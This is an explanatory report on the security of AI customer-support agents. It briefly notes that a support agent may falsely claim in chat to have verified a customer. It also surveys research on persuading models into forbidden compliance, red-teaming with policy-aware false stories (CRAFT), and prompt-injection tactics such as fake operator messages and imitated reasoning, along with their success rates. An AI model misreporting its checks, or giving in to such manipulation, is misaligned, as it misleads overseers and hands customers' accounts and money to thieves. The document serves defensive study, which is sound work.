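These are Clorox's allegations. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own security system "inept". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue. That ruling does not settle which company is right about the calls.

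If Clorox's account is accurate, a simple story was enough. The caller claimed to be a locked-out account owner, and the human agent skipped the identity check. Meta's explanation of the Instagram takeovers is quite similar.

The check had a weak point. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure that Clorox says it supplied. Human agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the caller had to give his MyID username and his manager's name. Many colleagues would know the manager's name and could perhaps guess the username, so a well-prepared impostor might have passed.

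The procedure also required the help desk to email a confirmation to both the employee and their manager after each reset. The manager's copy was especially useful because an intruder with the employee's new password might be able to read and delete the employee's copy. Clorox says the help desk sent neither email.

### What changes when software takes the calls

Human agents don't guarantee security either, so Wren could not solve its problem just by hiring some. But a chatbot fails differently, mainly because one person can ask it for so much in so little time.

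The caller in the Clorox case allegedly got into two employees' accounts in a day of phone calls. On Instagram, up to 20,225 accounts were compromised in 44 days, an average of about 460 a day, and the pace was probably much faster near the end, when the instructions spread. A help desk would need many human agents to make that many mistakes, and some of them would probably mention to each other that unusually many people had lost their email addresses that week. An AI support agent handles each conversation separately unless someone builds a way for it to detect patterns across them.

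The number of accounts doesn't measure the damage, though. Two accounts at Clorox led to a claim for $380 million, while many Instagram users presumably lost little more than a few days' access.

Researchers, like attackers, find these flaws quickly. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report that a few weekends of research into deployed support agents earned more than $50,000 in bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws.

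Human agents are inconsistent, and an impostor who reaches a strict one can hang up and try another. A model can also give different answers to the same message, and an attacker can try again with almost no effort. Once someone finds the problem, though, a fix is more reliable in software. Clorox says that it updated its reset procedure in January 2023 and held weekly meetings with the managers of Cognizant's team, but that the human agent still ignored the procedure that August. If Wren adds a check to its refund tool, the check applies to every conversation from then on. A faulty check would also apply to every conversation, as Instagram's did.

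Responsibility is also harder to pass on when a chatbot makes the mistake. A human agent can lose her job for giving away a password, and a contractor can lose contracts and its reputation, so both have a reason to be careful. A model has no such stake. Clorox can at least try to recover its losses from Cognizant, but when Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, the tribunal made the airline pay. If Wren replaces an outside help desk with its own support agent, it may have nobody to sue for such losses, unless its contract with the model's supplier covers them.

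Both kinds of help desk can keep good records. Clorox has recordings of the calls, and Wren can store every message and tool call. An investigator at Wren should rely on the tool calls, because the chat may include a false claim from the support agent that it verified the customer.

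## Why an ordinary polite request raises no suspicion

The attacker in the Instagram video ended his successful request with "Thank you". Models may be more likely to do what polite people ask. Or his politeness may have made no difference, and the request worked because an honest owner would have written much the same thing. If courtesy does influence models, Wren Lamps could look for one that ignores it. That wouldn't help if the message succeeded because it looked honest, since the model would still have no reason to refuse.

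### Seven ways to persuade a model

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents sway one another, counts flattery and deadlines as persuasion but excludes ordinary politeness and plain factual argument. By that standard, Ruth isn't persuading Wren's support agent when she writes "please", but she would be if she told it that it was much cleverer than other shops' chatbots.

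The best-known experiment, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked it for an insult and for instructions for making lidocaine, an anaesthetic, both of which it should refuse. Some prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Each of these had a control prompt of similar length and tone that left the principle out. To test authority, for example, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had assured them the model would help. In the control, the assurance came from someone who knew nothing about AI.

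Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then tested three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), all set to reason in writing before answering. This time they always asked how to make one of six regulated substances. In 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

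These are the compliance rates without and with each principle.

| Principle | What the user does | Insult, 2025 | Drug, 2025 | Drugs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Invokes an expert | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | Gets the model to do something easier first | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praises the model | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
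| Reciprocity | Does the model a favour first | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Says that time is short | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Says that the request is common or that others agree to it | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | Claims a bond, such as family | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

Both studies warn against ranking the principles, because the results depend heavily on wording. In the drug conversations, the 2025 control prompts all asked for the same instructions, yet GPT-4o mini complied with 0.7% of the controls for commitment and 99.9% of the controls for liking. Differences in wording that the researchers meant to be neutral changed compliance more than most of the persuasion did.

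The size of the 2025 effect also depended on the request and the model. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only about half of cases. In the rest, the model already complied or refused nearly always.

The later result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, because compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. But praise and favours, the principles closest to ordinary niceness, raised compliance by only seven points each. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, as in "The user is trying to butter me up".

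Some of the most effective prompts made a claim about who was asking. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes a role-play in which a woman asks how to make a steroid. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when she was a stranger and 66% of the time when she was "your sister". The sister prompt is more like the stranger telling Wren he is Ruth's husband than like a polite request.

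Neither study can show whether courtesy itself matters, because the researchers deliberately gave each persuasive prompt and its control a similar tone. They also measured what the models wrote in response to objectionable questions. A support agent that refunds a lamp is making a tool call as part of its normal job, and may respond quite differently to the same tactics.

### A haggling tactic that can backfire

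Customers who haggle often ask for a lot, hear no, and then ask for less. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In the original experiment with people, half of those who had refused a large request agreed to a smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models that August. The small request was for a negative opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved some criticism. The large request was to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

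After refusing the large request, Claude Opus 5 granted the small one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when Jordan asked for it directly. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 58.8% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Four of the five Anthropic models complied more often, while the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, complied less often.

Harmless conversation didn't make the models more compliant either. When Jordan began with a neutral factual question on the same topic, all nine models became less likely to grant the request that followed. This is consistent with the strong results for commitment, because there the opening request was an easier version of the objectionable one.

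Jordan also tried the tactic with requests that the models had refused in public tests. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the tactic did not significantly increase any model's compliance. A refund is also usable, so if Wren's support agent refuses to return $180, these results give little reason to expect that asking for $90 next will work better than asking for $90 at the start.

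### Saying please

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested the effect of courtesy more directly. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five versions each, from very polite to very rude, and gave them to GPT-4o. The model answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested more questions on models from three companies and mostly found the opposite. Neutral and very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and they shrank when the researchers combined results across subjects.

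*Mind Your Tone* (2026), which shares its main title with Dobariya and Kumar's paper, describes an earlier test of ChatGPT 4 with eight levels of politeness. The rudest prompt scored 76.5% and the politest 75.8%. The best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle. If politeness had a real effect, scores should rise or fall more steadily from the rudest level to the politest.

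Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated 22,500 responses in three languages for qualities such as clarity and depth in *No Universal Courtesy*, and found that the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model. Llama was the most sensitive to tone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against treating any single effect of tone as a lasting property of language models.

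These tests all measured the quality of the answers, and a model can answer more accurately without becoming more obedient. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* leaves compliance with safety rules to future research. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xhonneux and colleagues that exaggerated politeness made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. That finding may not apply to a customer who says an ordinary "thank you" when asking to update an email address.

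Researchers could test the effect of politeness in customer service fairly simply, by sending a support agent the same false refund claim with and without the courtesies and counting the refunds. None of these studies did that. Courtesy may still help a little with some models, but there is no good reason to think that the Instagram attacker needed it.

The man may have needed his request to sound ordinary. In a study by He and colleagues, impostors tried to get money out of AI personal assistants, using scripts written either by the researchers or by language models. Against Qwen3-8B, a small model, the human scripts succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best set of machine-written scripts 31.3%. The researchers think the machine-written scripts failed because they demanded unrealistic amounts without starting smaller and mentioned things that did not exist in the victim's life. The human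 scripts started with small sums and gradually increased them, and the models they fooled often judged each request separately, without adding up what they had already paid.

### What training could explain

A language model first learns to continue human text. People then rate its responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Meincke and colleagues suggest that both stages make models open to persuasion. In human text, people defer to experts and do favours for their families, and raters favour responses that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. The researchers call this the most plausible explanation, but they did not train any models to test it and say they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

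Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but models refuse some kinds much more reliably than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice of the kind a professional gives. The difference partly reflects good judgment, since such advice is often harmless. But it also suggests that models might put up little resistance to a request whose subject isn't alarming.

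Klerings and colleagues provide the best evidence that refusals can depend on something other than harm. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in different grammatical forms and tried each version ten times on each of 16 models that anyone can download. Every model was more likely to comply at least once when the request was in the conditional than when it was a plain command, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The researchers could use signals inside some of the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every form, but the models' refusals did not consistently depend on that information.

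The researchers traced this to the training examples. In the public training data for three families of models, between 59% and 87% of the prompts they analysed ended in a command. They then trained a model themselves. When all its examples of refusals were responses to commands, the model complied with harmful conditional requests 85% of the time. Making the examples grammatically varied reduced this to 8%, but raised the model's compliance with harmful commands from 0% to 23%.

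English speakers often make a command polite by changing its grammar, with "could you" or "I would be grateful if". A model that learned to refuse harmful requests from examples phrased as commands might therefore comply when the request is phrased politely. This is an inference, and it applies to requests that the model should recognize as harmful. Klerings and colleagues found no evidence that phrasing an everyday request as a command makes models refuse it, so Ruth would probably gain nothing by asking for her refund with "could you" instead of a command.

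The signs that models have learned to treat as suspicious are often dramatic. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher emailed two AI agents from his own address, claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused. One explained that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust its established contacts, all signs of "classic social engineering". A person who politely asks Wren to update an email address shows none of those signs.

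The experiments show that persuasion changes some models' responses, and that unvaried training examples can make refusals depend on a request's grammar. None of them examined how a deployed support agent was trained or traced an improper refund to its training. It is still reasonable to suspect that training has made support agents too trusting of routine requests, because they learn to be helpful and to refuse what looks harmful, and changing an email address looks helpful.

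An experiment by He and colleagues makes the suspicion more plausible. They trained Qwen3-8B further, rewarding it for checking claims and resisting pressure and penalizing it for dangerous actions. This reduced impostors' success rate from 84.3% to 38.8%. The model also learned to check honest requests more often. Before the training, it carried out all of them, checking first in at most 12.5% of cases. Afterward, it completed 87.5%, including 77.5% after a check, and wrongly refused 5%.

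So even a small model can learn to check more often, which its earlier training evidently hadn't taught it to do. But the researchers trained and tested the model in the same simulated world, where an agent could verify an honest request by contacting people it knew, which Wren's support agent can't do.

### When thieves and owners write the same words

Suppose Wren receives 10,000 requests to recover an account, and 100 of them come from thieves. Before anyone reads a request, the odds that it comes from a thief are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, which gave the value of a correct order number, also gives the value of wording:

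odds of a thief after = odds before × P(words | thief) / P(words | owner)

P(words | thief) is the probability that a thief would write this exact message, and P(words | owner) is the probability that an owner would. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, no matter how capable the reader is.

A model is therefore right to judge that such a message probably comes from the account's owner, because 99 in 100 do. The mistake is to treat 99% as good enough for an action that can make someone lose their account. If Wren grants every request, it gives away 100 accounts. Refusing every request would protect those accounts but lock out 9,900 owners.

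Wren might do better if thieves wrote differently from owners. Suppose half of thieves claim an emergency and only 1% of owners do. If Wren flags every message with that claim, it catches 50 thieves and bothers 99 owners. About one in three flagged requests is fraudulent, compared with one in a hundred overall, so the cue is useful. But the other 9,851 requests still include 50 from thieves, which now look more trustworthy because they have passed a check.

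Thieves can also adapt.

| How thieves write | Thieves flagged | Owners flagged | Thieves left | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half claim an emergency | 50 | 99 | 50 | 9,851 |
| They claim one as often as owners do | 1 | 99 | 99 | 9,900 |
| They never claim one | 0 | 99 | 100 | 9,901 |

Once thieves copy the owners' wording, a request flagged for mentioning an emergency is no more likely to be fraudulent than any other. If thieves never mention an emergency, Wren bothers only honest people. Copying takes a thief almost no effort. He can leave out the emergency, whereas an owner who really has one will probably mention it.

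The argument depends on how often customers and thieves each write a given message, not just on whether both could write it. Even politeness could be a clue if thieves were polite more often than customers. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of 250,000 conversations with AI and found that users were blunt in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. If Wren's customers wrote like that and every thief was polite, a polite request would have about a 14% chance of being fraudulent. But these were not customer-service conversations, and people who need help with a lost account may well be more polite. The clue would also disappear as soon as thieves stopped being polite.

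Thieves who copy one another are easier to catch. If hundreds of them paste the same message from a Telegram channel, software that compares conversations can detect the repetition, even though each message looks innocent by itself. A thief can get around this by asking another chatbot to reword the message.

The starting odds can also change. The 1% in this example is invented, and thieves might send half of all recovery requests on a weekend when instructions for an attack are spreading. Wren should then treat the same words with much more suspicion, but it would need information from outside the message to detect the increase in thieves.

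### Device, location and history

Wren can get more information about a request than its wording. A website can usually recognize a browser it has seen before and estimate where a connection comes from. It also has a record of the account's past activity.

Suppose 80% of the owners who ask for recovery use a device previously seen on the account, and only 2% of thieves do. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much a recognized device could help Wren tell owners from thieves.

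| Device | Owners | Thieves | Chance of a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7,920 | 2 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,980 | 98 | About 1 in 21 |

Wren would have separated most of the owners from nearly all the thieves even if all 10,000 people had typed identical messages. But the 1,980 owners on unfamiliar devices may include people who are locked out because they lost their phones.

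Location is the easiest of these signals to imitate. The Instagram attackers used a VPN to appear to be near their victims, and they only needed to know roughly where each victim lived. A thief could read that on the label of Ruth's parcel. If every thief did this, a familiar location would be as useless as copied wording for telling thieves from customers.

A familiar device is harder to fake, because the thief has to use the device itself or steal the code that the website uses to recognize its browser. But someone who lives with Ruth may be able to use her laptop. That person would then have both her device and her location, so Wren shouldn't treat them as independent evidence, just as it shouldn't treat two facts from the same parcel label as independent.

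The account's history can reveal things that the device and location don't. Wren could check whether the new email address has ever been on the account, whether someone changed the password yesterday, and whether the same address has turned up in requests about five other accounts. A thief can't change what happened last year, but if he gets into the account once, he can add his address, wait a few months and then ask for help as though it had always been there. A real owner's history can look odd too, for instance when they return after years away with a new phone and a new address.

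Like a customer's identity, this evidence is useful only if it reaches Wren by a route that the person in the chat does not control. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* overlooked a similar problem when they relied on their owner's account on Discord, a chat service, to check the alarming email. According to the email, an impostor controlled that account. The agents were right to reject the email, but if its story had been true, the impostor could have given them the same reassurance.

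Checking a story can be worse than not checking it if the attacker controls the check. In He and colleagues' hardest tasks, some agents that tried to verify a story reached the attacker's accomplice and then went ahead more confidently.

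## How well models keep to rules written in their instructions

Sometimes Wren's support agent has all the facts it needs to refuse a late refund. If Ruth asks for one on day 45, the order record shows when her lamp arrived and the system prompt gives the 30-day limit. But the limit exists only as text in the prompt, so whether Wren keeps its $180 depends on how reliably the model follows written rules.

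### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The runtime sends the model a single text in which markers label each message with its source. These markers are themselves text, so they help only if training has taught the model to treat the operator's messages differently from a customer's. An attacker can also write a message that imitates one from the operator.

Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models learn to rank instructions by source, an idea known as the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking OpenAI has since adopted. It puts instructions from the company that made the model first, then the operator's, then the user's, and finally anything in the results of tool calls.

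The model should work down this list. Let C_i be the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions at level i, and B_{i−1} the set of replies that the higher levels still allow. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one reply is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, if none is

Wren's rules forbid refunding the lamp on day 45. If Ruth asks for an answer in French, the model should give one, because it can do so without refunding the lamp. If she asks for the refund, the model should ignore that instruction, because it can't follow it without breaking the rules.

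This works when instructions conflict, but a lie may not create a conflict. A stranger who claims to be Ruth and asks for a new email address is making a request that Wren's rule allows from the owner.

To teach the ranking, Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program could mark as passed or failed. During training, another model wrote messages that conflicted with the instructions, tried them out and revised them. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training, and offered a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterward, although they made more attempts on the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, the rate fell to 7.1%.

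The training made the model slightly worse in a comparison of everyday chat answers. It included a set of tasks in which refusing counted as failure, and when the researchers left those out, the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of training, in which a model learns to work out how its instructions relate to each other before it answers, so that it can refuse the forbidden part of a request and still help with the rest. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that existing training examples lacked cases in which the operator and the user want entirely different tasks, and wrote 9,544 of them. In one, the operator asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user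 asks it to swap the capital and small letters in the operator's message. The model should treat the user's message as text to be tagged, even though it is phrased as a command.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of its normal performance a model kept when a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with its task. The new training raised that share by 34.3 percentage points for one small model and 19.4 for another. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and they say most earlier studies of this kind didn't either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary between operator and user brittle, because a model can give the user's request too much weight.

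### Tests with cooperative customers

The best-known test of customer-service agents is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built around an imaginary shop and airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and is quite similar to Wren.

A second language model plays the customer. It receives a name, a goal and some preferences, which the support agent can't see. The agent has a written policy in its system prompt and must find out what the customer wants, look up the records and make any changes the policy allows. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent picks the wrong lamp.

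Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome is correct. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any information they had asked for. The agent must pass both checks. This method is quick and objective, but it can miss a policy violation. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return and the agent doesn't ask for it, the database may still match the correct one.

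A company also needs to know whether its agent will get the same task right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials. For a task with c successes in n trials,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The final score is the average over all tasks. If an agent gets Ruth's refund right in six of eight trials, its pass^1 is 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

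GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. When the researchers removed the policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had mostly relied on common sense. In the airline, where the rules about baggage and fares are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent with a good record may therefore not be following the rules, since its customers' requests may not have depended on them.

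A later version, τ²-bench, adds a phone company whose customers have their own tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). For example, the agent may have to guide a customer through checking their phone's settings.

The 2024 scores describe models that companies may have replaced since, and newer scores also need to be read with care. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with more than one right answer, and its method of combining scores overrates some models.

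The simulated customers are also unusually easy to deal with. Some ask for things the policy forbids, but they don't plan how to get around it. The instructions for simulated phone customers in *InfoPO* (2026), which revised those of τ²-bench, include "Be helpful and cooperative". A high score is good news for Ruth, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to a customer who was trying to steal.

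### Customers who have read the policy

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced the cooperative customer with a dishonest one. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Their simulated customer has read the company's policy and wants something it forbids, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes.

The researchers' system, CRAFT, plays this customer using four components, each built on a language model. One picks out the relevant rules. Another chooses a false premise that would make the request acceptable, such as travel insurance that the customer never bought. A third lists true facts that the customer should not mention, and the fourth conducts the conversation.

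The test used 20 airline tasks adapted from τ-bench, each run four times. An attack succeeded only if the support agent carried out the forbidden action, so an agent that got confused and did nothing counted as safe. The results are for GPT-4o playing both the customer and the support agent.

| What the customer does | Succeeds in one try | Succeeds at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the policy to plan a false story (CRAFT) | 70.0% | 85.0% |
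| Appeals to the agent's emotions | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Claims to replace the agent's instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Keeps insisting | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Asks without any special tactic | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Uses a well-known role-play jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

A customer who simply asked for something forbidden got it more than 40% of the time, and using the jailbreak made success less likely. Each row covers only 80 conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the advantage of the planned story is large. Most of that advantage came from the false premise. Without the component that chose the premise, CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6%, close to the rate for simply asking. Removing the component that listed facts to avoid made little difference.

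With GPT-4o still playing the customer, CRAFT's success rate against the other four models ranged from 53.8% (DeepSeek-V3) to 80.0% (Qwen2.5 70B). Plain asking worked almost as often against DeepSeek-V3, at 52.5%.

Models kept to the rules much better in the shop tests. Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before changing anything, and gave it a token-checking tool that always reported failure. The agent could still change the order without using the tool, so the rule existed only as text. CRAFT got GPT-4o to break it in 2.5% of single tries and Qwen in 31.7%. Simply asking never worked on GPT-4o. A rule that requires the same step in every conversation may be easier for a model to follow than one that depends on the fare, the insurance and the reason for travel.

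These models are now old, and CRAFT had the full policy, which a real customer might have to guess. But CRAFT did not learn from its failures, whereas a determined thief would. The 70% figure is a poor estimate for any support agent in use today, though the experiment shows how misleading a test with cooperative customers can be.

### Reminding the model of its rules

Wren could respond by rewriting its system prompt. Nakash and colleagues tried three ways: telling the agent that the policy outranked everything else, repeating the whole policy before each reply, and repeating only the rules relevant to the request. The table shows CRAFT's success in the airline tasks, averaged over the five models.

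| Defence | One try | At least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| State that the policy comes first | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Repeat the whole policy | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| Repeat the relevant rules | 51.5% | 76.0% |

Stating the ranking in the prompt helped very little, which is a good reason to train models on it instead. Repeating the relevant rules cut the share of single tries that succeeded against GPT-4o from 70.0% to 36.2%, but it didn't help DeepSeek-V3 at all. Nakash and colleagues write that even this defence failed more than 80% of the time within four tries, although their figures for the individual models average 76%.

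Guo and colleagues tested similar reminders on GPT-5 Mini. The reminders helped the original model, but after the training they added little and sometimes made it worse. Wren may therefore find that a reminder which works with one model is useless or harmful with another.

More forceful rules can also make an agent refuse too much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) concludes that the operator's instructions have more effect on how readily a model refuses than on how well it distinguishes good requests from bad.

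### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these succeeded in making a model violate a policy. Every model violated policy at least some of the time in every job.

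In one of the jobs, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. The system prompt identified the current patient and included a rule never to look up anyone else. But in one conversation, a participant got the agent to disclose another patient's records. The lookup tool took the patient ID from the model, and ordinary software could have checked that ID against the current patient's.

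Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read. A dishonest customer at Wren would normally use the chat, so the lower figure is more relevant. Common tactics included fake messages from the operator, text that imitated the model's reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun. Most of these look nothing like a polite customer's request, and a filter might catch many of them.

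The organizers then collected the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 tries. Because these attacks had already worked, an ordinary person making 100 attempts should expect to succeed much less often.

Gray Swan has repeated the exercise with newer models, though only with hidden attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition involving 13 models from families such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because an attack now counted only if the agent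 also hid the harmful action from its user. The competition ran again in several months of 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What a 2% failure rate means

Suppose Wren buys a model that gives in to a forbidden request only 2% of the time. A thief who tries once will probably fail. If he tries n times, and each try has the same chance p of success regardless of the others, his chance of succeeding at least once is

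1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. He reaches an even chance after 35 tries.

| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

How much this matters depends on the action. If Wren receives 100 improper refund requests for $180 each, it can expect to pay two of them and lose $360, which may be cheaper than hiring someone to check. But if all 100 are attempts to take over Ruth's account, one success is enough for her to lose it, even if the chatbot refuses about 98 of them.

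The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but they usually aren't. A 2% average could mean that the model always gives in to two kinds of request out of 100 and never to the rest, in which case a thief would gain nothing by repeating the same request. Results usually fall between full independence and this extreme, as they did in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the measured rates.

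| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but gives much too high a figure for 100, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Guo and colleagues' human attackers also succeeded less often than they would have if their attempts were independent. About 0.4% of attempts on the trained model succeeded, which should give about a 19% chance of success over 52 attempts, the average per task. The attackers succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks.

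But a real attacker learns from failure, so later tries can be more likely to succeed. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their improved GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising. Attackers also share what works. If one person finds a wording that gets past Wren's agent and posts it on Telegram, everyone who copies it starts with a much better chance than 2%.

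If Wren allows only five tries per account, the thief's chance of getting into Ruth's account falls to about 10%. The limit has to apply to the account rather than to the chat, because he can always open a new chat window. But he could also use up the five tries on purpose to prevent Ruth from getting help. And if he doesn't care whose account he gets, he can try once on each of 100 accounts, which brings his chance of getting into at least one back to 87%.

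Detection can help more. Suppose Wren detects 5% of failed attempts and permanently blocks the thief the first time it detects one. On each try, he has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 4.9% chance of being caught. Even with unlimited tries, his chance of succeeding before Wren catches him is 2/6.9, or about 29%. This works only if failed attempts look suspicious and Wren can identify the same person in a new chat. It also can't stop a thief who succeeds on his first try.

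### Whether better models will solve the problem

Models have become much harder to manipulate in some ways, so it is reasonable to object that many of these results come from old models and that Wren can wait for better ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. In OpenAI's own tests, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in other material.

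In the 2025 public competition, by contrast, a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly safer. The later improvement may have come more from training against attacks than from greater general ability. Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their training made a small model much more resistant without making it better at science or mathematics.

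Attackers are improving too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But every model tested became significantly less resistant when the attacker was a more capable AI system. Even small models can be useful attackers. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-8B to write attacks on general-purpose agents. Its success rate against GPT-5 rose from 17.6% to 25.5% when it reasoned before writing.

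Nearly all of the recent progress has been against prompt injection, but a dishonest customer may only need to lie. Even GPT-6 gave in to He and colleagues' impostors about one time in six. That test used it as a personal assistant rather than a support agent, but no comparable figure shows current support agents resisting false stories 99.95% of the time. Wren might also choose a cheaper model, and in Mellafe Zuvic's experiment the cheaper models attempted forbidden actions about three times as often as the flagships.

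A better model can help when the facts are in the records. The agent can check the reservation if a customer falsely claims to have bought travel insurance, or the price if Ruth asks for $400 back on a $180 lamp. Models could eventually get such cases right almost every time, but even rare errors matter when a thief can attempt the same action thousands of times.

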